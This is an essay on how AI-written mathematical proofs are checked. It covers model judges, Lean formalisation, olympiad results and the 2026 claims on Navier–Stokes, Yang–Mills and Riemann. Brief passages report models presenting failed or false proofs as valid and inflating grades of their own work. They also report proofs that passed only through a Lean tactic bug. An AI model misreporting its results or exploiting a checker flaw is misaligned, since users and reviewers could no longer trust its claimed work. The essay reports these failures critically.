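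The Putnam and IMO results are good evidence that search over informal reasoning can work with an informal checker. DeepSeek's verifier also avoids the problem that made step rewards fail for R1, because it doesn't have to divide a proof into steps or label each one. It checks the whole proof and lists the errors it finds.

### One error is enough

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 reviews is a very strict test. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study this rule by itself in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They review a proof several times and reject it if any review finds an error.

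The pessimistic rule suits proofs because a subtle mistake is easy to miss but hard to explain away once someone has pointed it out. Suppose each review has a 40 per cent chance of catching an error. A majority vote will usually miss it, since most reviews do. But if the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of eight catches it is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98 per cent. Huang and colleagues found in their tests that adding reviews hardly improved the results of a majority vote but kept improving those of the pessimistic rule.

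More reviews also produce more false alarms. If each review wrongly objects to a correct proof 2 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of correct proofs pass all eight reviews, but only 27 per cent pass all 64. DeepSeek's search can tolerate this because it revises a rejected proof and tries again, but a teacher who marks each exam paper once could not tolerate so many wrong rejections.

Reading a long proof over and over is also wasteful. In the version that worked best, the model reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for at most seven reviews, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades, a single review by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct proofs and caught about 66 per cent of the wrong ones. (Huang and colleagues' table omits the second figure, but it follows from their combined score.) The stepwise reviews raised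 the share of wrong proofs caught to 81.6 per cent but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted to 85.0 per cent.

Some of those losses may not be real. Huang and colleagues read 20 proofs that the human graders had passed and GPT-5-mini had rejected. In 10 of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. In 6 its objection was minor, and in 4 it was nonsense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The researchers did not check the accepted proofs in the same way, so they would not have found errors that both the model and the graders had overlooked.

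They also used the rule to guide revision. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 IMO when it answered without revising. With 12 reviews of the whole proof in each round of revision, it scored 17 and used roughly ten times as many tokens. With the stepwise reviews, it scored 22 and used roughly eight times as many. These are single runs on six problems, graded by the researchers, and on one problem the revised proofs were worse than the original.

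### How often do model graders agree with experts?

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compares ways of combining three cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on the same 1,000 graded proofs. The judges were also given a correct solution to each problem. The error rates below follow from Grayzel's published precision and recall and from Huang and colleagues' figures.

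| Checker | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one review | about 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, up to seven reviews | 18% | 15% |
| Three cheap models, majority vote | 16% | 9% |
| Three cheap models, all must accept | 7% | 22% |

Huang and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it had all 7 points, while Grayzel also counted those with 6. Within each study, a stricter rule accepts fewer wrong proofs and rejects more correct ones. In Grayzel's, the total number of mistakes barely changes, from 137 in 1,000 with the majority vote to 121 with the unanimous rule, a difference that chance could explain.

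The three models, each from a different company, individually accepted about 10, 18 and 28 per cent of the 659 wrong proofs. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong proof in only about 3 cases, but this happened in 45, so their errors are evidently correlated.

On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdict about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at a hundredth of the cost. Grayzel mentions another study in which cheaper judges had no reference solution and fell about 10 per cent behind the best models. A reference solution seems to make judging easier, but open problems don't have one.

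By October 2026 researchers were using the strict rule to grade proofs in bulk. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) accept a university-level proof only if none of eight reviews finds a substantive error. Their judge also has a reference solution. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) shows the same trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections. A new grading procedure cut false acceptances of ordinary-language proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but false rejections rose and overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

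Model judges agree less with experts on proofs closer to research mathematics. For *LemmaBench* (2026), which takes its problems from recent mathematical papers, experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted. They upheld between 67 and 83 per cent, depending on which model had written the proofs. When the judge had to approve every step, it rejected some proofs for imprecision that a mathematician would ignore. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven judge models with PhD-level graders on university mathematics, and reports that the usual way of using a model as a judge gives verdicts that correlate poorly with expert opinion.

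### Are the checkers keeping up with the provers?

MathArena and its earlier study, *Proof or Bluff?*, had both people and models grade USAMO proofs, which allows a rough comparison over one year. The figures here are for models that graded their own proofs using a marking scheme.

| Exam | Model | Human grade | Model's grade for its own proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | o3-mini | 2% | 46% |
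| USAMO 2025 | Claude 3.7 | 4% | 44% |
| USAMO 2025 | o4-mini | 19% | 38% |
| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% |

Self-grading was close to useless in 2025 and fairly good a year later. A model with a human grade of 95 per cent can't inflate its score by much, but GPT-5.4 also graded the other two models' proofs almost exactly as people did. But the human grades of 2026 were not fully independent of the model judges. The reviewers could read the judges' explanations, and for the two geometry problems they assumed that the judges had found all the errors. A model had also drafted the marking schemes, and people had to revise most of them because several were not good enough. Some, for example, ruled out small variations on a valid approach. After the grading, MathArena found that small flaws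 in the schemes' wording had still often misled the judges.

On olympiad problems, checkers have improved along with provers, partly because they are often the same models. DeepSeek starts each round of prover training from the verifier. The drawback is that a model may tend to overlook the same mistakes it tends to make.

A better prover makes fewer mistakes on the same problems, which makes a checker's job easier, but people then set harder problems. In Grayzel's test, about a third of the proofs were correct, as were 86 per cent of the proofs his judges unanimously accepted. If the judges kept the same error rates on problems so hard that only 5 per cent of proofs were correct, about 37 per cent of the accepted proofs would be correct. The real figure might be lower, since errors in advanced proofs are likely to be harder to see. In the *LemmaBench* reviews, a sixth to a third of the accepted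 proofs failed, which is consistent with a fall like this, but 44 proofs are too few to conclude much.

No study here follows provers and checkers on a common scale over several years, so we can't tell which is improving faster. The comparison may also become harder to make. Huang and colleagues concluded that the standard collections of graded proofs are no longer reliable for the strongest models, because the models find errors that the human graders missed. Once a checker is better than the people who test it, they can't tell from a disagreement who is wrong.

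### Arguments without an agreed standard

DeepSeek's method needs experts to give similar scores to the same proof, but even in mathematics their agreement is limited. For *GTBench* (2026), experts graded models' proofs in graduate-level graph theory and often differed over partial credit. Agreement, measured by a coefficient where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 between pairs of experts and from 0.48 to 0.64 between an expert and a model judge. A verifier trained on such grades would learn one expert's grading habits along with the mathematics.

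The method also depends on two features of proofs that most arguments lack. First, one real error invalidates a proof as written, so it makes sense to reject a proof after one valid complaint. Second, a complaint about a proof, such as that line 12 divides by zero, is usually easy to check once someone has made it, and the meta-verifier relies on this.

A legal opinion that six weeks is a "reasonable time" for delivery may rest on four earlier cases and still be persuasive if one of them turns out to be a poor comparison. Lawyers can disagree about whether it is a poor comparison, so a meta-verifier would face the same dispute as the verifier. Because a competent opponent can object to every step, a pessimistic checker would reject good opinions along with bad ones.

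Parts of a legal opinion can be checked much like a proof. A model can check whether the cases exist, whether the quotations are accurate, and whether the conclusion contradicts something on an earlier page. One such error may be serious enough to send the opinion back, and a second model could confirm it. These checks would filter out careless opinions, but if two conflicting opinions both passed, they would not show which is right.

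## On the same mathematics, have proofs in ordinary language or in Lean gone further?

An olympiad problem can have one proof in English and another in Lean, unlike the opinion about the six weeks, which nobody can write in Lean. Since 2024 companies have tried both languages, first on the same contests and then on open research problems. How the two compare depends on whether the task is finding a proof or being sure it is correct.

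### AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

The IMO sets six problems over two days, each worth 7 points. Students have four and a half hours each day. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had solved four of that year's problems, scoring 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised program, solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the other three in Lean.

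AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. A neural network reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how promising the state is. A tree search like AlphaGo's explores the suggestions, and the network learns from the proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. For training, Google DeepMind had a language model translate a very large number of problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof could learn even from a bad translation, because it was still a definite statement to prove or refute.

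AlphaProof kept learning while it worked on the olympiad problems, which people had translated into Lean by hand. It generated variations on each problem and trained on them until it could prove the original. This took minutes for one problem and up to three days for others. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored the proofs by the contest's rules, but a student who scores 28 points does so in nine hours and without that translation.

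### Five problems out of six in both languages

In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the International Mathematical Olympiad problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access, code or other tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*.

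The two companies had their proofs marked differently. OpenAI hired former IMO medallists, and three of them graded each proof and agreed unanimously on whether it was correct, as its researcher Alexander Wei explains in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, but the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing and any human involvement, according to Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*.

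Two companies also reported results in Lean that summer. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four problems in three days and a fifth after the contest, and Harmonic's Aristotle solved five. The table also includes the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest with twelve problems. Axiom, a start-up specialising in AI for mathematics, took part in Lean.

| System | Contest | Language of proof | Result | Time or compute | Who or what checked it |
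|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | IMO 2024 | Lean, and a formal language for geometry | 4 of 6 (28 points) | Minutes to three days per problem | Programs, then two mathematicians |
| OpenAI's model | IMO 2025 | Ordinary language | 5 of 6 (35 points) | Nine hours in all | Three former medallists per proof, whom OpenAI hired |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | IMO 2025 | Ordinary language | 5 of 6 (35 points) | Nine hours in all | The olympiad's coordinators |
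| DeepSeekMath-V2 | IMO 2025 | Ordinary language | 5 of 6 | Up to 16 rounds of search | Experts |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | IMO 2025 | Mostly Lean | 4 of 6, later 5 | Three days for the first four | Mostly the kernel |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | IMO 2025 | Mostly Lean | 5 of 6 | No comparable figure | Mostly the kernel |
| A later DeepSeek model | Putnam 2025 | Ordinary language | 86% of the points | Same search as DeepSeekMath-V2 | The Putnam's organisers |
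| ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 | Putnam 2025 | Lean | 11 of 12 | Nine hours | The kernel |
| Axiom's AxiomProver | Putnam 2025 | Lean | 12 of 12 | Some problems after the exam had ended | The kernel |

We have only OpenAI's statement that the graders who scored its proofs were strict, but it published the proofs unedited, so anyone with the training can grade them again. The choice of grader matters less for Lean, because anyone can check a published proof with Lean's kernel. The times given for both kinds of proof are the companies' own claims.

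In the summer of 2025, Lean systems were still behind. ByteDance's system took three days to solve four problems, while the two ordinary-language models each solved five in nine hours. By the Putnam in December, the Lean systems had caught up. Their scores don't clearly show that they were ahead, because the systems had different amounts of time and computing power, and nobody has published a comparison in which both kinds of system had equal resources. Contests like these may also now be too easy to separate the best systems.

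The table compares systems by the language they wrote their proofs in, which may differ from the language they reasoned in. AlphaProof searched through Lean tactics directly. The newer Lean systems from ByteDance and Harmonic also use models that reason in ordinary language about a possible proof before writing it in Lean. Some of Lean's progress in 2025 was therefore probably progress in informal reasoning, with Lean's kernel catching mistakes.

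### Training on "hard-to-verify" tasks

OpenAI has said little about how its olympiad model learned to write proofs. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown describe reinforcement learning on "hard-to-verify" tasks, longer thinking, and several agents working in parallel. Three people did the final work over about two months, using a technique Wei had been developing. Progress on tasks without an exact check first encouraged them, but they did not explain what supplied the reward on those tasks.

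People can't have done all the grading at OpenAI. In June 2025, a month before the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao said of olympiad proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder notes that he meant the huge number of attempts a model makes in training. A model presumably did much of OpenAI's grading, perhaps in a way similar to the verifier that DeepSeek described four months after the contest.

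On the sixth problem, which none of these systems solved, OpenAI's model used a lot of computing and then wrote that it had no answer. A few months earlier, the models that Petrov and colleagues tested had almost always presented their failures as solutions. Brown also describes a Stanford mathematics professor who had been sending him the same hard problem with each new reasoning model and had always got a wrong answer. The olympiad model couldn't solve it either, but it reported that it couldn't. These are only two cases, and MathArena's later test with false theorems shows how often strong models still presented false proofs as valid in 2026.

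The interviewer asked whether the result meant that informal verification, at a large enough scale, could match or surpass formal verification. Brown answered, "I would not say that's the right takeaway." Wei called the two "orthogonal", meaning that progress in one is separate from progress in the other. His team had chosen informal mathematics because it posed the same difficulties as many other tasks, and far more of the world can be reasoned about informally than can be formalised. Brown added that a general model could use Lean as mathematicians do, and that the combination might be better than either alone.

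Brown's caution seems right, because the score measures how well the model finds proofs, which the medallists then verified. OpenAI has not published how many bad proofs the model accepted or how many good ones it threw away, so the reliability of its own checking is unknown.

One could also object that olympiad proofs are not very hard to verify. Three medallists agreed on every one of them, and the proofs are short and can be compared with a known solution. Five of the six problems in 2025 also asked for a particular number or set of values, which a program could have compared with an answer key. The other, a geometry problem, asked only for a proof.

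However, a correct value earns few points at the olympiad without a proof, and proofs are hard to verify because an expert needs time to mark each one. Unlike with the legal opinion, though, experts mostly agree on the verdict. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can work without an exact check when experts share a standard, but much weaker evidence that it can work when they don't.

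### The Navier–Stokes proof

Wei also said in the interview that the Millennium Prize Problems were "still very far away". The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000. He based his view on how long people work on different problems. An olympiad problem takes a brilliant student an hour and a half, and a research result might take the same person 1,500 hours, while mathematicians across whole fields have spent lifetimes on the Millennium problems.

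On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. The official problem can be settled by proving any one of four statements. Under A and B, the flow always stays smooth, and under C and D, it can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved C and D.

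OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Some agents first worked on an easier problem, about fluids without friction. When they solved it, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. It also used its programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They sent 2.7 million messages, wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, and had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, then took another 17 hours to write a proof in Lean and verify it.

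Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would be 880,000 hours of work. That is an upper limit, since the group may not have been that large from the beginning, but it is in the range Wei had thought such problems would require. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost of the computing at several million dollars.

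The agents seem to have searched mostly in ordinary language and mathematical notation, since the Lean work came afterwards. They could run code, but OpenAI does not describe how they rejected false leads. The search also had a good starting point in a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed, which combines infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their method needs an external force on the fluid, and they had not been able to make that force smooth, as the prize problem requires. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the same approach, with AI models, to solve a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

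The force limits what the result means for mathematics. Most specialists want to know whether a fluid can blow up with nothing pushing it. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the most important one isn't.

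### Who has checked it?

OpenAI released the 166-page ordinary-language proof and the Lean proof on the same day, so we can compare how long it takes to become confident in each.

The Lean proof immediately gave mathematicians confidence in the result. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the one they cared about, as Quanta Magazine points out, but they did not have to follow the argument. Mathematicians made much slower progress with the 166 pages. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he doubted that any person had completely verified the proof. Two weeks after the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was still very difficult to extract any understanding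 from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after a serious rewrite, but said it "is not written for humans".

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed in a criticism published on 6 October that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

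If so, the Lean proof supports the theorem but doesn't verify the paper's argument for it. The 166 pages could contain a serious error even though their conclusion is true. Nobody seems to have found one, but a reader who wants to use a technique from the paper elsewhere would have to check it separately, because the kernel has checked only the Lean version of the argument.

### The 722 manuscripts

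Also on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts belong to 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

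About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Readers found an error within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a proof and revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs and some to clarify conditions. People could have read only a fraction of the 722 manuscripts in one day, so the small number withdrawn is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

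False positives are a particular concern in an evaluation this large. More than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems did not lead to a family of published results. If the model wrote a wrong proof for each of these and an informal checker accepted just 1 per cent of them, the collection would gain about 36 false results, or roughly one for every ten families. The model may have reported failure on most of those problems, which would make the real number lower. A Lean proof rules out a false positive for any result that has one, provided that the formal statement is right.

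Outside confirmation of OpenAI's results has been slow. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that an advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed them, and adds that experts normally need months or years to review a major result. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the group as having confirmed the results, but OpenAI's own account is that it consulted the group on how to release them. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the Clay Institute considers a prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and the solution has won general acceptance.

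The kernel can check a finished proof, but it can't show how much searching or human help went into finding it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

### Proofs that their readers don't understand

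Later in October OpenAI announced results on three more old problems. One concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of half of the Millennium problem about it, the half that asks for a proof that the theory has a sound mathematical basis. The ordinary-language proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI withheld it while a committee of five physicists assessed the claim.

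The committee said it was satisfied on 10 November, fifteen days after the announcement. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked whether the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They published that version, which is about a million lines of code. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages they wrote. Five people probably could not have reached a verdict that quickly by reading the prose proof line by line.

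Lean played an even larger part in the next claim. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He posted a four-page note, and the full argument is in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he admits he does not yet fully understand. Maynard put the chance that the proof is correct at 98 or 99 per cent.

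Reports differ on how far others have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. The newspaper's later article says that nobody outside the team has yet reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists ran the code through the kernel but did not report on the formal statement.

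On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can blow up without an external force, the version of Navier–Stokes that specialists care about most. Their 79-page paper also has a Lean version but depends on a numerical calculation they had not released. By late November, no one outside their team had checked it.

### Finding a proof and being sure of it

In mathematics contests, systems that write Lean now do at least as well as those that write in ordinary language. The comparison is less clear in research. The most prominent results of 2026 came from general language models, and in the Navier–Stokes case the agents had their proof before GPT-6 Astra started writing the Lean version. This suggests that informal reasoning is at least as good for finding proofs. But companies chose which problems to attempt and which successes to announce, and no one appears to have given a Lean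 prover such as AxiomProver the same open problems and the same computing power.

AxiomProver led the public leaderboard on Lean's website in September 2026, with 264 problems solved. The problems are hard, but most already have a published solution in ordinary language. The leaderboard therefore mainly tests whether a system can turn known mathematics into Lean, and it doesn't show whether proofs in ordinary language or in Lean have gone further.

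Lean is well ahead for making sure that a proof is correct. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader has to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. A model's approval of a research-level proof in ordinary language is much less reliable, as the *LemmaBench* reviews showed. Newer judges may do better, but even if 95 per cent of the proofs they accepted were right, about eleven of the roughly 216 results without a Lean proof in OpenAI's October collection would be wrong.

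Proofs in ordinary language used to have an advantage over Lean proofs, because a proof that convinced its readers usually also taught them why the theorem was true. AI-written proofs have weakened this advantage. Wei called the style of the 2025 olympiad proofs "a little atrocious", though Brown said that ChatGPT could make them more readable while keeping them correct. Buckmaster called an early AI proof in his own project "the most horrendous" he had ever read. If mathematicians can't follow the prose version either, they have less reason to prefer it to the Lean one.

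Formalisation has also become much faster. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, less than a fifth of the time spent finding it. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), on John D. Cook's blog, put the computing cost of formalisation at $1 million or $2 million and guessed that paying people to do it would have cost about ten times as much. If these rough figures are anywhere near right, it makes sense to search for a proof in ordinary language and then have a model write it in Lean, at least for results that matter enough.

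More than half of the main results in the October collection had no Lean proof when OpenAI published them. Some may rely on areas of mathematics that Lean's library doesn't yet cover, and others may not have been attempted yet. But a gap in a proof can also prevent it from being formalised, so the results that still lack a Lean proof after many attempts deserve the most suspicion.

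## What do formal checks fail to catch?

Lean's kernel can't check that a statement means what its author intended. A reader could judge that at a glance for the theorem about even numbers, but it is much harder for research mathematics. When a model writes thousands of Lean statements, people might not check them at all.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 13. Equivalently, for every number N there is such a p greater than N. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture for well over a century. Here is an attempt to state it in Lean, with a complete proof.

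```lean
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The kernel accepts this, but the conjecture is no closer to a proof. The mistake is the arrow, which means "if … then" and should be ∧, which means "and". As written, the statement means that for every N there is a number p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. In logic an "if" claim is true whenever its condition is false, so p = 0, which is never greater than N, is enough to prove it. Somebody skimming a long file could easily miss the mistake because the wrong version still looks natural.

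Lean's conventions can also change what a claim means. Lean defines division by zero as 0, and for natural numbers it also defines 2 − 3 as 0. The familiar rule (a − b) + b = a therefore fails for natural numbers in Lean, since (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, not 2. A prover given this rule could search forever without finding a proof.

Such mistakes are common even in the problem sets researchers use to compare provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from five of these sets and their later versions. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults. The software could also prove just under 400 of these, for instance by finding a counterexample or by showing that a statement's assumptions contradict each other, so that anything follows from them. These numbers aren't error rates, since the versions overlap and many flagged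 statements may be fine. The checks also miss some faults because they can't recognise a missing condition. One Lean version of a linear algebra exercise left out the theorem's requirement that a space be finite-dimensional. Another problem asked for an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version covered only the inequality.

The kernel also protects users only if it runs on the proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in one Lean tactic let the tactic report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug.

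Careful review reduces the number of wrong statements but doesn't eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of more than 7,500 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind and outside contributors. A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every addition. The contributors have still had to correct 291 statements, and an audit of a fixed set of 100 found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of the 14 differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original problem, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one of them would get more credit than it deserved.

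The library's maintainers look for mistakes by proving small test theorems about each new definition and by running provers on both the statements and their negations. A surprisingly easy proof usually means someone has made a mistake. False statements are harder to notice. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on statistical learning theory, three false Lean statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI agent that was supposed to prove them. The agent kept failing and proposing larger and larger rewrites of the proof until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement when attempts to prove it repeatedly fail.

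It also helps if the people who claim a proof did not write the statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took its Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem from this library and changed only technical details such as notation and imports. OpenAI therefore had little opportunity to adjust the statement, deliberately or not, to fit its proof.

### When the original problem is misstated

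An accurate translation into Lean doesn't help if the original statement is wrong. In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean system, proved problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Nguyễn (2025) reported the proof on a Lean discussion forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that, before anyone got excited, somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the Lean statement was right.

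Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which appeared in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Its proof did not seem to help with the harder version, which appeared in a 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that this omission made the problem follow from a known result. Bloom thought Erdős might simply have written the question down wrongly. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof happened not to need it.

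A system that attempts many problems will tend to solve those whose formal statements are mistakenly too easy. Suppose that 3 per cent of 1,000 open problems have a formal statement much weaker than intended, and that a prover solves 90 per cent of those but only 1 per cent of the others. It will solve 27 misstated problems and about 10 correctly stated ones, so nearly three quarters of the proofs the kernel accepts will be of the wrong statement.

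*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind study in which only 13 of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems (6.5 per cent) were "meaningfully correct". A complete Lean proof would expose the solutions with faulty arguments, but not a valid answer to a question other than the one intended. It would therefore close only part of the gap between candidate and correct solutions, although the paper says it closes the gap.

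Sometimes the intended question is unclear until somebody tries to answer it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that was worded vaguely on the website. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had proved one reading of it in Lean, starting from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Meanwhile, people on the website's forum worked out which reading Erdős had probably meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and they came to regard the problem as solved. Several attempts to state problem 978 in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions, which the website now includes.

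### Using Lean to mark answers in ordinary language

If models could reliably translate mathematics into Lean (autoformalisation), Lean's kernel could check much of what other models write in English. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a judge that uses this method can be trusted. The judge works in four stages, and a correct answer can fail at any of them.

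1. A program extracts the final answer from the written solution. It may misread the answer, or fail to see that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same.
2. A model translates the problem and the answer into a Lean statement. The translation may be false even though the answer is right.
3. Lean checks that the statement makes sense, before anyone tries to prove it. A faithful translation can fail here because of a syntax error or a concept that the library lacks.
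4. Software searches for a proof. It may run out of time even if the statement is true.

When no proof turns up, the answer may therefore be wrong, or something may have gone wrong along the way.

Bourigault and colleagues had a small Qwen model write 32 solutions to each of the 378 competition problems in MATH-500 that have a short answer a program can compare. For each problem, they kept up to four of the most common answers. They then had a second small model write four Lean statements for each answer, and tried to prove the statements with a set of standard tactics.

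| Furthest stage reached | Share of 1,403 answers |
|---|---|
| No usable Lean statement | 53% |
| Lean rejected the statement | 18% |
| Lean accepted the statement, but no proof was found | 19% |
| Proved | 10% |

Many of these answers were wrong, so even a good judge would not prove them all. But the most common answer was right about 91 per cent of the time, and Lean proved an answer for only 28 per cent of the problems.

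Lean can also prove a statement that doesn't capture the original problem. An automatic check classed 74 per cent of the proved statements as true and not trivial, but one person's reading of a sample of 45 suggested that only about 43 per cent of all the proved statements captured the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one Lean statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true but leaves out everything else the problem asks for. In another case, Lean rejected the translation of the right answer, 16√3. One of the 32 solutions gave 16, and the translating model turned this into "16 = 16", which Lean proved, so a judge that accepted any proof would have picked the wrong answer.

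Proofs were much more reliable when they covered answers that the first model gave often. The most common proved answer was right 96 per cent of the time when at least three quarters of the 32 solutions had a proved answer, but only 20 per cent of the time when less than a quarter did. Only about ten problems in the latter group had any proof, so the 20 per cent figure is very uncertain.

Bourigault and colleagues therefore built a judge that accepts a proved answer only if enough of the 32 solutions support it, and otherwise abstains. They wanted 95 per cent confidence that at most 15 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong. They split the data in 20 ways, and under the stricter of their two statistical tests the judge failed to meet this standard in every split. With a translating model specialised in Lean, the share of problems with a proof rose to 79 per cent, and the judge met the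 standard in 17 of the 20 splits. It then accepted answers to about 48 per cent of the problems, and 98 per cent of those answers were correct.

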